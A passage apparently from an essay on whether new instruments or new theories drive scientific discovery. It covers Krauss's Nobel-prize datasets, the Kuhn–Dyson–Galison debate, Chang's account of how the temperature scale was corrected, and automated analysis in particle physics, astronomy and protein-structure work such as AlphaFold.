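With only two categories, theory and method, experimental findings had to go under "method". The discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up counts as a method, although Greenwald notes that the astronomers used established technology. Charles Kao's work on optical fibres counts as theory, because he calculated how far light could travel through pure glass.

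The same prizes can support quite different accounts of science. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler (2025) examined 53 years of physics prizes and found that the discoveries fit a basic premise of Kuhn's account.

### Krauss's 761 discoveries

The largest dataset comes from Alexander Krauss of the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics. He used it in several papers and a book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026).

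Krauss began with all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes, including the economics prize, between 1901 and 2022. To cover earlier work and work that never won, he added 228 discoveries, not counting duplicates, from seven textbooks that list the 100 greatest scientists. This gave him 761 discoveries by 982 people. He used the paper that announced each discovery to identify its methods and instruments, and recorded more than two dozen facts about each case.

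Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, concludes that every major discovery required sophisticated methods or instruments. In his book, he makes the stronger claim that each discovery paper relied on a *new* method or tool.

A tool can lead to a discovery in three ways. AcademicJobs, a university careers site, gives these shares for the Nobel discoveries:

- In 47 per cent, the discoverers used a tool that somebody else had made.
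- In 25 per cent, they made the tool themselves and then used it.
- In 28 per cent, the discovery was itself a method or tool, such as STED microscopy.

The last figure agrees with the book, where Krauss counts 149 prize-winning methods among the 533 discoveries. Together, the last two shares mean that 53 per cent of the winners had created a new tool. Greenwald's figures give a similar share, 58 per cent, for his shorter period.

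These shares do not measure how often instruments improve through the discoveries they make possible. Krauss traced each discovery back to a tool but did not check whether the discovery later improved one. X-rays, for example, count as a discovery made with a discharge tube, whether or not they helped anyone build a better tube.

Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, also traced the origins of over 350 fields and consistently found a new method or tool behind them. Statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each led to more than ten fields. However, about a quarter of the fields are themselves the study of a method or tool, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography. Laser physics could hardly have existed before the laser, so for these fields the link is true by definition and adds little evidence.

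### Luck

Many well-known discoveries were accidents. Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) found reports of a lucky moment in about one in six of the major discoveries. Krauss argues that most of this luck came from using a powerful new tool for the first time. Röntgen, for example, did not expect X-rays, but anyone with a similar discharge tube could have found them.

The discovery of pulsars supports the argument that new instruments lead to discoveries, because Bell and Schisler found them independently while looking for different things. The discovery of the cosmic microwave background counts against it. Dicke's receiver was suitable for detecting the radiation, but it had existed for nearly two decades before Penzias and Wilson made the discovery by persistently investigating unexplained noise.

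One in six may also be too low, because scientists do not always admit in print that they were looking for something else, and Krauss could count only reported cases.

### The shrinking delay

Krauss found that the average delay between a new tool and a discovery made with it fell from 30 years in the 1800s to 6 in the most recent period. AcademicJobs reports that 51 per cent of the discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool.

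Part of the fall could come from the way delays are measured. Modern experiments use many tools, and the newest one they need is likely to be recent. Suppose that a discovery needs n tools, with ages spread at random between 0 and 60 years, and that the newest one sets the delay. The average delay is then

60/(n + 1) years.

| Period | Average delay found by Krauss | Number of tools that gives a similar delay in this model |
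|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 30 years | 1 |
| 1900–1950 | 21 years | 2 |
| 1950–2000 | 10 years | 5 |
| Most recent | 6 years | 9 |

In this model the delay shrinks fivefold even though scientists are no quicker to use a new tool. The most recent figure is also the least certain, because Nobel Prizes come 21 years after the discovery on average and many important discoveries made since 2000 have yet to win one.

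### What counts as a tool

Krauss counts statistical techniques and mathematics as *methods or tools*, along with physical instruments. His book puts new mathematical techniques first among the tools that opened fields in physics and related disciplines. By this definition, a theorist who uses only mathematics is still using a tool, so it is almost certain that every discovery will depend on one.

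Krauss's 2024 paper reports that 23 per cent of the discoveries made since 1900 involved no experiment and 6 per cent no observation. A discovery that involved no observation can hardly have depended directly on a microscope or a telescope, so the share that needed a new physical instrument must be below 100 per cent. Working out how far below would require coding instruments separately from mathematics and statistics.

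Krauss replies that theories also depend on instruments. His main example is quantum theory, which people often regard as a product of pure thought. Max Planck did introduce the quantum in 1900 to explain new, precise measurements of heat radiation. But this is a weaker kind of dependence, because other physicists had the same measurements and did not arrive at the quantum.

### Tools that led nowhere

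A list of discoveries leaves out every tool that never led to one. Suppose laboratories develop 1,000 new tools and 20 of them lead to major discoveries. A study of those discoveries would correctly trace each one to a new tool, but a funder who pays for another tool would have only a 2 per cent chance of a major discovery. Seeliger's electron-lens corrector, which never let anyone see anything new, would not appear in a dataset like this one.

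Krauss claims that how fast new fields open depends mainly on how fast scientists create tools. Testing that would require counting all new tools, including the failures, and checking whether discoveries became more frequent when new tools did.

A tool can also be necessary for a discovery without being the deciding factor. In Krauss's data, the discoverers had a PhD in 96 per cent of the Nobel cases, but few people would conclude that doubling the number of PhDs would double the number of discoveries.

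Krauss's best answer is that a discovery that needs a tool has no chance of being made before the tool exists, and afterwards several people can make it. This argument is strong when rival groups make the same discovery soon after a tool appears, because the tool was probably the last thing missing. It is weaker when the tool has been available for decades. Krauss also ran regressions that allowed for differences such as discipline and geography. According to AcademicJobs, they explained at most a quarter of the variation.

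Reviewers have been favourable. Krauss quotes Evans's review in *Nature*, which called the book "paradigm challenging" and "deeply researched". Lutz Bornmann reviewed it in *Scientometrics*, but he has also written a paper with Krauss, so he is not fully independent. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a commentary on the paper about luck, criticises Krauss for not citing a closely related study in *Nature Communications*. It also raises the problem of discoveries that nobody makes because nobody built or shared the tool, which no list of discoveries can include.

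### The rise of methods papers

In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026), Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann studied ordinary research rather than prize lists, analysing 3,117,335 papers in science, medicine, engineering and agriculture. They found that the share of papers whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. The share rose in all the disciplines, and among rarely cited papers as well as famous ones.

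To find the methods papers among three million, they trained a program to recognise them from the words in titles and abstracts. They chose ten pairs of journals, each with a methods journal and a general one, such as *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* and *Journal of Neuroscience*. The program distinguished papers from the two kinds of journal with 93.9 per cent accuracy.

That figure measures how well the program guesses which kind of journal a paper came from, which is not quite the same as recognizing papers that introduce a method. For astronomy, the "methods" journal was the *Astrophysical Journal Supplement Series*, which also publishes large catalogues of stars and galaxies. For physics, the general journal was *Physical Review Letters*, where the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope published an early paper on it. Krauss and colleagues list that paper elsewhere as a clear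 example of a methods paper, but in their training data it would have counted as a non-methods paper.

Studies also differ in what they count as a methods discovery. Krauss and colleagues class the papers on fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), giant magnetoresistance and the fractional quantum Hall effect as non-methods papers, while Greenwald counted the prizes for all three as prizes for method.

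The timing of the rise is also puzzling. Among the most cited 1 per cent of papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year until 1988, and by 3.42 points a year from 1988 to 1991. Krauss and colleagues credit cheap computers, statistical software, digital instruments, the Human Genome Project and the World Wide Web. But the genome project began in 1990 and the Web appeared in 1991, so neither could have started a rise in 1988.

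The long-term rise is more convincing than the sudden jump, because the database may have contributed to the jump. Web of Science, the main source for Krauss and colleagues, has routinely included abstracts only since about 1991, and the program may identify more methods papers when it has more text to analyse. However, they excluded papers without abstracts, and report that under 3 per cent of papers lacked an abstract, a title or a date. Their second database, Scopus, can't be used to resolve this, because its coverage is comprehensive only from the mid-1990s.

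### Large research facilities

Measuring what a tool adds requires comparing similar work done with and without it. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It compares 310,086 papers based on work at 88 large facilities, such as synchrotrons and neutron sources, with about 3 million other papers by the same last authors. In many fields the last author leads the team, so the comparison largely removes differences in talent between teams.

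A paper counted as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. After adjustment for team size, journal, year and other factors, 37.9 per cent of the facility papers were novel, compared with 36.4 per cent of the others. The gap was larger in the health sciences, where 62.3 per cent of facility papers were novel, compared with 57.7 per cent of the others. Facility papers also drew on a slightly wider range of disciplines overall, but not in the physical sciences, for which most of these machines were built.

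These differences are small for such expensive machines, but the study compares papers that used them with papers that used smaller or more ordinary instruments, rather than with papers that used none. An unusual list of references is also weak evidence of a major discovery, and an average over 310,086 papers would hardly change if a few of them were as important as the discovery of the Higgs boson.

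Some of the small advantage may come from the choice of projects rather than the facilities themselves. Scientists have to compete for time there, so they probably propose their more original projects and do routine work elsewhere.

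## Whether instruments or theories drive scientific revolutions

Dyson's tally of tool-driven revolutions was a reply to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Dyson and Kuhn meant slightly different things by "revolution", so counting revolutions cannot show which of them was right.

### Kuhn's paradigms

In Kuhn's account, a *paradigm* is the set of theories, standards, model solutions and techniques that a scientific community shares and teaches to its students. Kuhn used the word loosely at first, and Parker (2018) notes in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* that one critic counted 21 different uses of it. Most scientists spend their time on *normal science*, solving puzzles within the paradigm.

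Kuhn called results that do not fit the paradigm *anomalies*, and thought that scientists were usually right to keep the paradigm anyway. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, calculated where an unknown planet must be and found Neptune. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most of their colleagues suspected a mistake, and a loose cable turned out to be the main cause.

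If anomalies persist, the field may enter a *crisis*, and a revolution follows if a rival paradigm is available. Kuhn thought the old and new paradigms were *incommensurable*, meaning their followers use the same words for different things and have no neutral language for comparing them. Newton's "mass", for example, never changes, while Einstein's can turn into energy.

Kuhn saw better instruments mainly as part of normal science. Atwood's machine, two weights hung over a pulley, tested Newton's second law about a century after Newton published it. But he also thought instruments help start revolutions, because scientists build special equipment to measure what they expect, and the more exactly they know what to expect, the more easily they notice when something is wrong. No theory ruled out X-rays, one of his examples, but their discovery shocked physicists, who had to repeat earlier work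 with discharge tubes in case unnoticed rays had affected it.

### Dyson's objection

In the talk that Rickard excerpted, Dyson complained that Kuhn hardly mentioned tools and based his idea of a revolution on one example, quantum mechanics. The second complaint is unfair, since Kuhn also wrote at length about Copernicus and about Lavoisier's chemistry.

In *Practice All the Way Down*, the historian Peter Galison traces Kuhn's emphasis on theory partly to Kuhn's training as a theoretical physicist. Kuhn's doctoral work at Harvard improved a method for calculating the properties of metals. For one energy in lithium, the improved method gave 0.706, where an earlier calculation had given 0.700. Galison describes this work as normal science, in the sense Kuhn later gave the term.

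Dyson thought that good tools would give scientists clear answers about nature, but Parker gives a counterexample. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the speed of sound from new measurements of heated gases and the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid. The measurements were wrong too, and the two errors cancelled to give almost the right speed.

Dyson also counted as revolutions changes that Kuhn's definition excludes, such as the discovery of DNA's structure with X-rays. Parker argues that this was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because molecular biology did not overthrow an earlier paradigm.

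Dyson was more conciliatory in a passage reproduced in *Kuhn and Galison* (2019). He accepted that science needs both new concepts and new tools, and called the disagreement between Kuhn and Galison "largely a difference of emphasis". But Kuhn and Galison do disagree on one factual question, whether experiments and instruments change at the same time as theories.

### Galison's brick wall

Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, compares three pictures of science. The logical positivists, philosophers active in Vienna in the 1920s, thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories come and go. Kuhn and others argued that a new theory also changes what scientists observe, so a revolution disrupts both at once. Galison proposes instead that theory, experiment and instrument-making each have their own breaks, which usually come at different times. He compares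 them to the rows of a brick wall, where the joints are staggered so that the wall doesn't split along them.

When a theory changes, experimenters can go on using instruments that both sides trust. Galison points out in *Trading Zone* that spectroscopists kept measuring through the quantum revolution of 1926–27. A break can also come in experiment before it comes in theory. Theory seemed to rule out high-temperature superconductors so firmly that some researchers looking for them did not tell their bosses.

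Instrument-making has its own continuity. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) describes two families of particle detector. Cloud chambers and bubble chambers gave detailed pictures of a few events, while Geiger counters and spark chambers counted large numbers of them. Physicists taught their students the skills of each family for decades, until the two merged in electronic detectors that could produce pictures of many events.

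Fraunhofer's dark lines fit this view well. They were just as useful for measuring glass after Kirchhoff and Bunsen explained them, and after physicists explained them again with quantum theory.

But Galison allows the breaks to come in any order, or even together, so hardly any episode could prove him wrong. His account is more useful as advice to historians than as a theory of what causes revolutions.

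### Experiments without theories, and instruments made of them

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiment can proceed independently of theory. Experimenters often find an effect when they have no theory to test. In 1800, for instance, William Herschel noticed that some of the coloured filters he used to observe the sun let through more heat than others, which led him to discover infrared radiation.

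Hacking also thought that the best reason to believe in electrons is that physicists can use them to affect other things. This is close to a return link, because antiprotons pass his test once physicists use them in a collider. Galison objects that Hacking undervalued theory, since Hacking refused to accept black holes and gravitational lenses. Astronomers now use galaxy clusters as gravitational lenses.

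The French philosopher Gaston Bachelard took almost the opposite view, writing in 1934 that instruments are theories in material form. This describes the lens correctors that followed from Scherzer's proof. It also describes an ionisation gauge well, because nobody can interpret its reading without a theory of how electrons ionise gas. But how an instrument behaves depends on its materials, whether or not its designers understand them. The theory of the gauge, for example, left out the soft X-rays that misled its users for 30 years.

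Bachelard's view raises a problem. If an instrument embodies a theory, a test of that theory with that instrument seems to be circular.

### Correcting the thermometer

The philosopher Hasok Chang examined a case of this kind in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Anyone who marks equal divisions on a thermometer assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Checking this would require already knowing the true temperature. The choice of liquid also affects the reading. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all be set to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26.

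Scientists improved the temperature scale in stages:

1. People could feel that liquid in a tube rose when it got warmer. The tube was also more consistent than their hands, which can disagree about the same bowl of water, so they came to trust the tube.
2. They chose melting ice and boiling water as fixed points and divided the space between them into degrees.
3. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He chose air.
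4. Lord Kelvin defined temperature from the theory of heat engines, so that it did not depend on any particular substance.
5. Kelvin and James Joule used that theory to correct the air thermometer.

Regnault's test needed no theory of heat, but it could show only that air thermometers were consistent, not that their readings were correct. The vacuum gauges that stuck near 10⁻⁸ Torr also agreed with one another, even when the actual pressure was lower.

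Kelvin's definition uses an ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂. The temperatures are then in the ratio

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Nobody can build such an engine. But the theory also relates the error of a gas thermometer to the cooling of the gas when it expands through a porous plug, the same effect that later helped to liquefy helium. Joule and Kelvin had to measure this cooling with ordinary thermometers, and physicists had also used thermometers to test the theory behind the correction.

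This circle did little harm because the correction was small. Regnault found that air at constant pressure expands by 0.3670 of its volume at 0 °C as it warms from 0 to 100 °C. If it shrank at the same rate below 0 °C, its volume would reach zero at −100/0.3670, or −272.5 °C. Allowing for the cooling, which is about a quarter of a degree per atmosphere near room temperature, moves absolute zero to about −273.2 °C, a correction of only 0.7 degrees. A 1 per cent error in the thermometer that measured the cooling would make the correction wrong by about 1 per cent, or less than 0.01 degrees. Physicists can repeat the measurement with the corrected thermometer to reduce the remaining error further.

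Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use what they learn with it to correct it. The process would be viciously circular if each round left the error as large as before, or if no result could have counted against the theory.

Other gases provide a check. Regnault's figure for carbon dioxide, 0.3710, puts absolute zero at −269.5 °C, three degrees away from the figure for air. Carbon dioxide also cools about five times as much as air when it expands. Correcting for this cooling with modern values brings the two estimates of absolute zero to within a degree of each other. If the correction had moved them further apart, physicists would have had good reason to doubt the theory.

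Chang judges iteration by whether its results become more precise, more consistent and more widely applicable, and does not claim that it must lead to the truth. The thermometer improved in all three ways, and this direct loop worked even though it started without a perfect instrument or a proven theory.

### Tools on both sides in neuroscience

Parker examined five major changes in neuroscience and concluded that new tools directly caused none of them. One concerned whether the nervous system is a continuous net or consists of separate cells. Camillo Golgi invented a stain that made nerve cells visible, and concluded that they formed a net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain to argue that the cells were separate, and his view won.

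Parker's strongest example is the discovery that adult brains grow new neurons. Joseph Altman found evidence of this in rats and cats in the 1960s, using a radioactive marker that labels newly made DNA. Michael Kaplan added evidence from electron microscopes in the 1970s. Most of the field rejected or ignored their results until the 1990s because they believed the adult brain was fixed. But researchers changed their minds only after laboratories had a marker that was easier to use and better ways to tell neurons from other brain cells, so tools probably contributed more than Parker allows.

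Parker also underrates instruments in the dispute over how neurons signal to one another. John Eccles believed that the signal was electrical, and the philosopher Karl Popper encouraged him to state this precisely enough to be refuted. Eccles's group then recorded from neurons in a cat's spinal cord with extremely fine-tipped glass electrodes and saw the opposite of what he had predicted. Parker credits Popper's influence rather than the electrodes. Popper's advice may have made Eccles willing to give up his theory, but the group could not have done the test without the electrodes.

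Part of the disagreement comes from Parker's definition of a revolution, which follows Kuhn in requiring a change in concepts. Under this definition, a tool that transforms laboratory work can still belong to normal science. His main example is optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off. Ed Boyden, who helped develop it, wrote in 2015 that it had not yet caused a major paradigm shift.

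### Is science cumulative?

Krauss argues in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* that science mostly accumulates. He finds that scientists have abandoned only about eight of more than 750 major discoveries, or 1 per cent, and have not completely abandoned any major field or any major method used across fields.

The 1 per cent figure is weak evidence against Kuhn because Krauss's list of prize-winning and textbook discoveries favours ideas that lasted. A similar list drawn up in 1780 would probably have included phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were supposed to release.

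Kuhn would also have expected most discoveries to last. He thought revolutions were rare and that knowledge accumulates during normal science, as *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* explains. A revolution also doesn't have to discard the old theory's results. *Revolutionary Science* points out that Newton's mechanics still got astronauts to the moon. Kuhn claimed that concepts such as mass had changed meaning, and counting abandoned discoveries does not test that claim.

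Krauss's finding about methods is a stronger objection, because it counts against the idea that a revolution changes everything at once. It supports Galison, who expects instruments to survive a change of theory.

The physicist Steven Weinberg answered Kuhn more directly. According to Physics World's *What revolution?*, he accepted the birth of Newtonian physics as a paradigm shift but argued that no later change in physics, including relativity and quantum mechanics, fits Kuhn's description. He thought the "hard parts" of theories had steadily gained in scope and accuracy. He may be right about the equations, but Kuhn was more concerned with what scientists take them to mean.

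### Three revolutions compared

Much of the dispute disappears if we ask separately what starts a change, what makes it possible and what settles it.

| Change | What started it | What made it possible | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity | Conflict between theories of motion and light | Electromagnetic theory | Measurements of fast electrons, then theoretical preference |
| Quantum mechanics | Radiation measurements that existing theory could not explain | Precise instruments and new mathematics | Agreement with the spectra of atoms |
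| Acceptance of moving continents | Unexpected magnetic stripes on the sea floor | Magnetometers and the older idea of continental drift | Symmetry of the stripes |

Kuhn mainly explains what starts a change and why scientists resist it. Dyson's argument is strongest on what makes a change possible. Galison and Hacking help explain how an experiment can settle a dispute between people who hold different theories.

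Relativity is the best case for the view that theories drive revolutions. Galison argues that the problem of synchronising clocks, familiar from railways and telegraphs, helped Einstein to rethink time. Physics Today's *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* finds this convincing, but Physics World's *Railways and the roots of relativity* reports that some historians of physics were not convinced. Even if Galison is right, the clocks gave Einstein a way to think about the problem rather than a new measurement.

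Physicists needed instruments to test rival theories of how an electron's mass grows with its speed. Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer measured this growth using electric and magnetic fields. Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz both predicted a mass of m/√(1 − v²/c²), where m is the mass at rest. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, this is 2.29 times the mass at rest, while Max Abraham's theory gives 1.82 times. Kaufmann's results favoured Abraham. Lorentz was ready to give up his theory, but Einstein doubted the experiment. In 1908, Bucherer's results supported Einstein and Lorentz.

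Galison uses this episode to argue against Kuhn, because the theorists disagreed about what mass was but accepted the same experiment as a test. But the experiment could not distinguish between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's, because their formulas were identical. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory largely because it was simpler and more general, which is the kind of judgement Kuhn emphasised.

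In quantum mechanics, instruments and theory are harder to separate. Physicists in Berlin made the heat measurements that led Planck to the quantum in 1900, partly to set standards for the lighting industry. The measurements revealed an anomaly, but resolving it took another quarter century of theoretical work.

Instruments drove the revolution in geology by supplying evidence for an older idea. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea. In 1955 a survey ship towed a magnetometer, a device navies had used to find submarines, off the west coast of North America. The readings revealed stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews suggested that new rock forms at ocean ridges, becomes magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field as it cools, and then spreads out on both sides. Since the field reverses from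 time to time, the stripes should be symmetrical about the ridge. David Gooding, reviewing Galison's book, notes that some geophysicists distrusted the magnetic images until they recognised this symmetry.

Instruments may drive revolutions more often in some sciences than in others. In Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar suggests that they matter most where the subject is too complex for theorists to calculate. Predicting the most stable crystal of even a simple molecule, for example, is far harder than growing one. The histories of accelerators and microscopes fit this idea. Accelerator physicists could work out phase stability from known laws, but microscopists could not have predicted from any theory that violet light would switch a jellyfish protein back on.

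## Automated analysis and AI-designed instruments

Instruments in particle physics, astronomy and genomics now produce far more data than people can examine, so computers analyse most of it.

### From scanning tables to triggers

In a bubble chamber, charged particles leave trails of bubbles in a liquid that is about to boil, and cameras photograph them. CERN's two-metre chamber, which started in 1965, produced more than 40 million photographs in 12 years, according to CERN's *Bubble chamber photo from 1961*. People called scanners searched the film for interesting events, working in four-hour shifts because the work strained their eyes. One of them, Madeleine Znoy, set a record of 750 images in a shift, or one every 19 seconds. She missed nothing, though the physicists thought she must have. Even at her speed, scanning all the chamber's photographs on one table, day and night, would have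 taken about 24 years.

Computers took over calculation before visual inspection. Around 1960, machines at Berkeley recorded points along each particle track on punched cards, and an IBM computer used them to calculate the particles' properties. Berkeley Lab puts the total at about 1.5 million events a year.

The LHC produces up to about a billion collisions a second, and CERN cannot read out all of them. Its experiments use a *trigger*, a fast automatic filter that decides which data to keep. The CMS Collaboration's *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024) gives enough detail to follow one typical second of 2018 through CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors:

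1. The ring holds 2,544 pairs of colliding proton bunches, and each pair meets 11,245 times. That makes 28.6 million crossings, with an average of 38 collisions in each, or about 1.1 billion collisions.
2. Custom electronics, called the level-1 trigger, check coarse data on energy and on muons. They have about 4 microseconds for each crossing. Bunches can cross every 25 nanoseconds, so up to 160 crossings are waiting for a decision at any moment. About 100,000 crossings pass.
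3. A farm of computers reconstructs the particles in these 100,000 events. It can spend about 0.6 seconds on each, so it has to work on some 60,000 at once.
4. The computers save about 9,000 events in three streams.

| Stream | What CMS stores | Events per second, 2018 | Events per second, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full data, processed within days | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Parked | Full data, processed when computers are free | 3,000 | 2,660 |
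| Scouting | Only a summary of the reconstructed particles | 5,000 | 17,000 |

Full data were therefore kept from only about one crossing in 7,000. A scouting summary was about 8 kilobytes in 2018, compared with a megabyte for a standard event. Graphics processors made most of the later increase in scouting possible by speeding up reconstruction.

### What a filter throws away

The trigger permanently discards the events it rejects, so physicists must decide in advance what an interesting event looks like. They usually select for high energies, because low-energy collisions are extremely common and most are already well understood.

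The rejected data can be valuable. Scouting's smaller files allowed CMS to accept muons of much lower energy. Using data from 2017 and 2018, CMS measured how often a light particle called the eta meson decays into four muons, and found that this happens about once in 200 million decays. Earlier experiments had set only an upper limit, which was more than 100,000 times less precise.

Trigger software can also miss particles that live unusually long, because most of it assumes that every track starts at the collision point. This assumption greatly reduces the number of possible tracks to test, but a long-lived particle could travel some distance before it decays, and the tracks of its decay products would then not point back to the collision point. The CMS Collaboration's *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) calls the standard methods usually inadequate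 for such particles and describes special triggers for them, though these help only with kinds of particle that someone has already imagined.

### Triggers for the unexpected

CMS now also runs two triggers that have no particular particle as their target. One of them, AXOL1TL, uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress a description of an event into a few numbers and then rebuild the description from them. The network learns from randomly chosen collisions, so it rebuilds ordinary events well and strange ones badly. In the version introduced in 2025, the anomaly score is

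Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where xᵢ are the original measurements and xᵢ′ the rebuilt ones, according to Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. If the network turns the measurements 2, 5, 1 into 2, 4, 1, the score is 1. If it turns 2, 9, 7 into 3, 5, 2, the score is 1 + 16 + 25, or 42, and the trigger is much more likely to keep the event.

The second trigger, CICADA, works on the pattern of energy deposits before any software identifies particles. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* reports early signs that CICADA catches events the standard level-1 triggers miss, particularly those with many low-energy particles (*ML-HEQUPP*, 2026).

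So far the two triggers have found only known particles. Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that the triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. The J/ψ and Z particles stand out among the AXOL1TL events, and the rarer, heavier Z is more strongly enriched. This is reassuring because the network was given no information about either particle. Researchers have not yet searched these events for new particles.

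CMS has finished a similar search in older data collected with ordinary triggers. It used five anomaly-detection methods to look for a heavy particle that decays into two unusual *jets*, or sprays of particles. The largest excess that any of the methods found at any mass was 2.9 standard deviations (σ). Chance alone produces a 3σ excess about once in 740 tries, so an excess of 2.9σ is unremarkable in a search over many masses.

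To check that the approach could find a real particle, the physicists tried one of the methods on the top quark without telling the software which events contained it. The quark appeared clearly, and they could estimate its mass from the anomalous events. Vami also shows that the methods' generality made them less sensitive than a search designed for the right particle, though all five were more sensitive than a search with no selection on the jets' structure. A search designed for the wrong particle could be less sensitive than one with no selection.

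*DECADE* (2025) points out that existing anomaly triggers favour events with high momentum and miss anomalies with lower momentum, and proposes a correction that makes the threshold independent of momentum. ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, had little time to use its first anomaly trigger, GELATO, before the LHC shut down until 2030. Giacalone gives GELATO's rates as 1 event a second at the first stage and 0.1 a second at the second, compared with targets of 500 and 10 a second.

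### From Galaxy Zoo to the Rubin Observatory

Astronomers reached the same limit with images of galaxies. In 2007 a group of them started Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sorted galaxies by shape. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications of nearly 900,000 galaxies, or around 45 for each galaxy. The volunteers also noticed things that were not on the form. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked about a strange smudge beside one galaxy, which turned out to be a huge cloud of gas, still glowing from light that the galaxy's centre had given off when it was much brighter.

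The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on 30 June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Its 3.2-billion-pixel camera takes an image about every 40 seconds. Software subtracts an earlier image of the same area from each new one, leaving only what has moved or changed in brightness, and sends an alert for each change. Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car, sitting on a mountain* (2026) puts the expected number at up to seven million alerts a night. A person who spent one second on each would need 81 days without a break to check one night's alerts at that rate. Public services called brokers use software to sort the alerts for astronomers.

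The actual flow has been smaller and less regular. According to Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026), a fault in the camera's cooling system stopped the telescope from observing for eleven nights in November. After observing resumed, 17 processed images gave 23,301 good detections, or about 1,370 per image. At that rate, a ten-hour night of 900 images would give about 1.2 million detections, although the number varies a lot with the part of the sky and the colour filter.

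Mistakes in sorting do less harm at Rubin than at the LHC because Rubin keeps its images, so astronomers can search them again with better software. But a brief explosion may have faded by then, and they will have missed the chance to study it with other telescopes.

### Genomes that nobody can fully read

In genomics, sequencing machines produce data faster than experts can interpret it. UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins, has one section that experts check by hand and another that computers fill in automatically. Between 2010 and 2024 the checked section grew from about 515,000 proteins to 570,000, while the automatic one grew from about 10 million to 245 million. Experts had therefore checked about one protein in 20 in 2010 and one in 430 in 2024.

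Software usually predicts what a new protein does by finding a similar one whose function is known. This works well for common families of proteins but badly for proteins unlike any that biologists have studied. Like the LHC's triggers, the software is most likely to miss the least familiar cases.

By 2023, experts had classified only about 0.1 per cent of the roughly 71 million possible changes of a single building block in human proteins as harmful or harmless. AlphaMissense, an AI system from Google DeepMind, gave a definite prediction for 89 per cent of the 71 million. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, explains that the system estimates how a change might affect a protein's function from how well evolution has preserved that part of the protein and from the structure surrounding it. The predictions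 help doctors decide which mutations to investigate, but they are not measurements.

### A closed loop in protein structure

Its knowledge of protein shapes came from AlphaFold, the clearest case of AI inside an instrument loop. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Biologists have collected the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. Most came from X-ray crystallography, though many of the more recent ones came from cryo-electron microscopy.

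AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of these structures. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. In a blind test in 2020, competitors used protein sequences to predict structures that were not yet public. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 0.28 nanometres for the next best entry. Google DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Kohli reports that over three million people have used them.

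AlphaFold can in turn help with a long-standing problem in crystallography. A detector records the strength of the X-rays scattered by a crystal but not their phase, the position of the waves' crests, and calculating the structure requires both. A crystallographer who has a roughly correct model, which AlphaFold can supply, can calculate approximate phases from it, combine them with the measured strengths and then improve the model.

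In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger's group tested this on X-ray data for 215 recently published structures. An automatic procedure started from AlphaFold's prediction, corrected it using the data and gave the result back to AlphaFold as a guide for the next prediction. In 87 per cent of cases it placed at least half of the chain within 0.2 nanometres of the published structure. Predictions have also been combined with electron microscope images. In 2022 a group used both to study the nuclear pore, a huge gateway in the wall of the cell nucleus, and modelled about twice as much of its framework as earlier groups had.

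The first half of this loop clearly meets the test of necessity, because AlphaFold could not have learned protein shapes without the archive. The second half meets it less clearly, because crystallographers could already find phases by adding heavy atoms to a crystal or by starting from a related protein. For many structures, AlphaFold therefore saves time and effort on work that was already possible.

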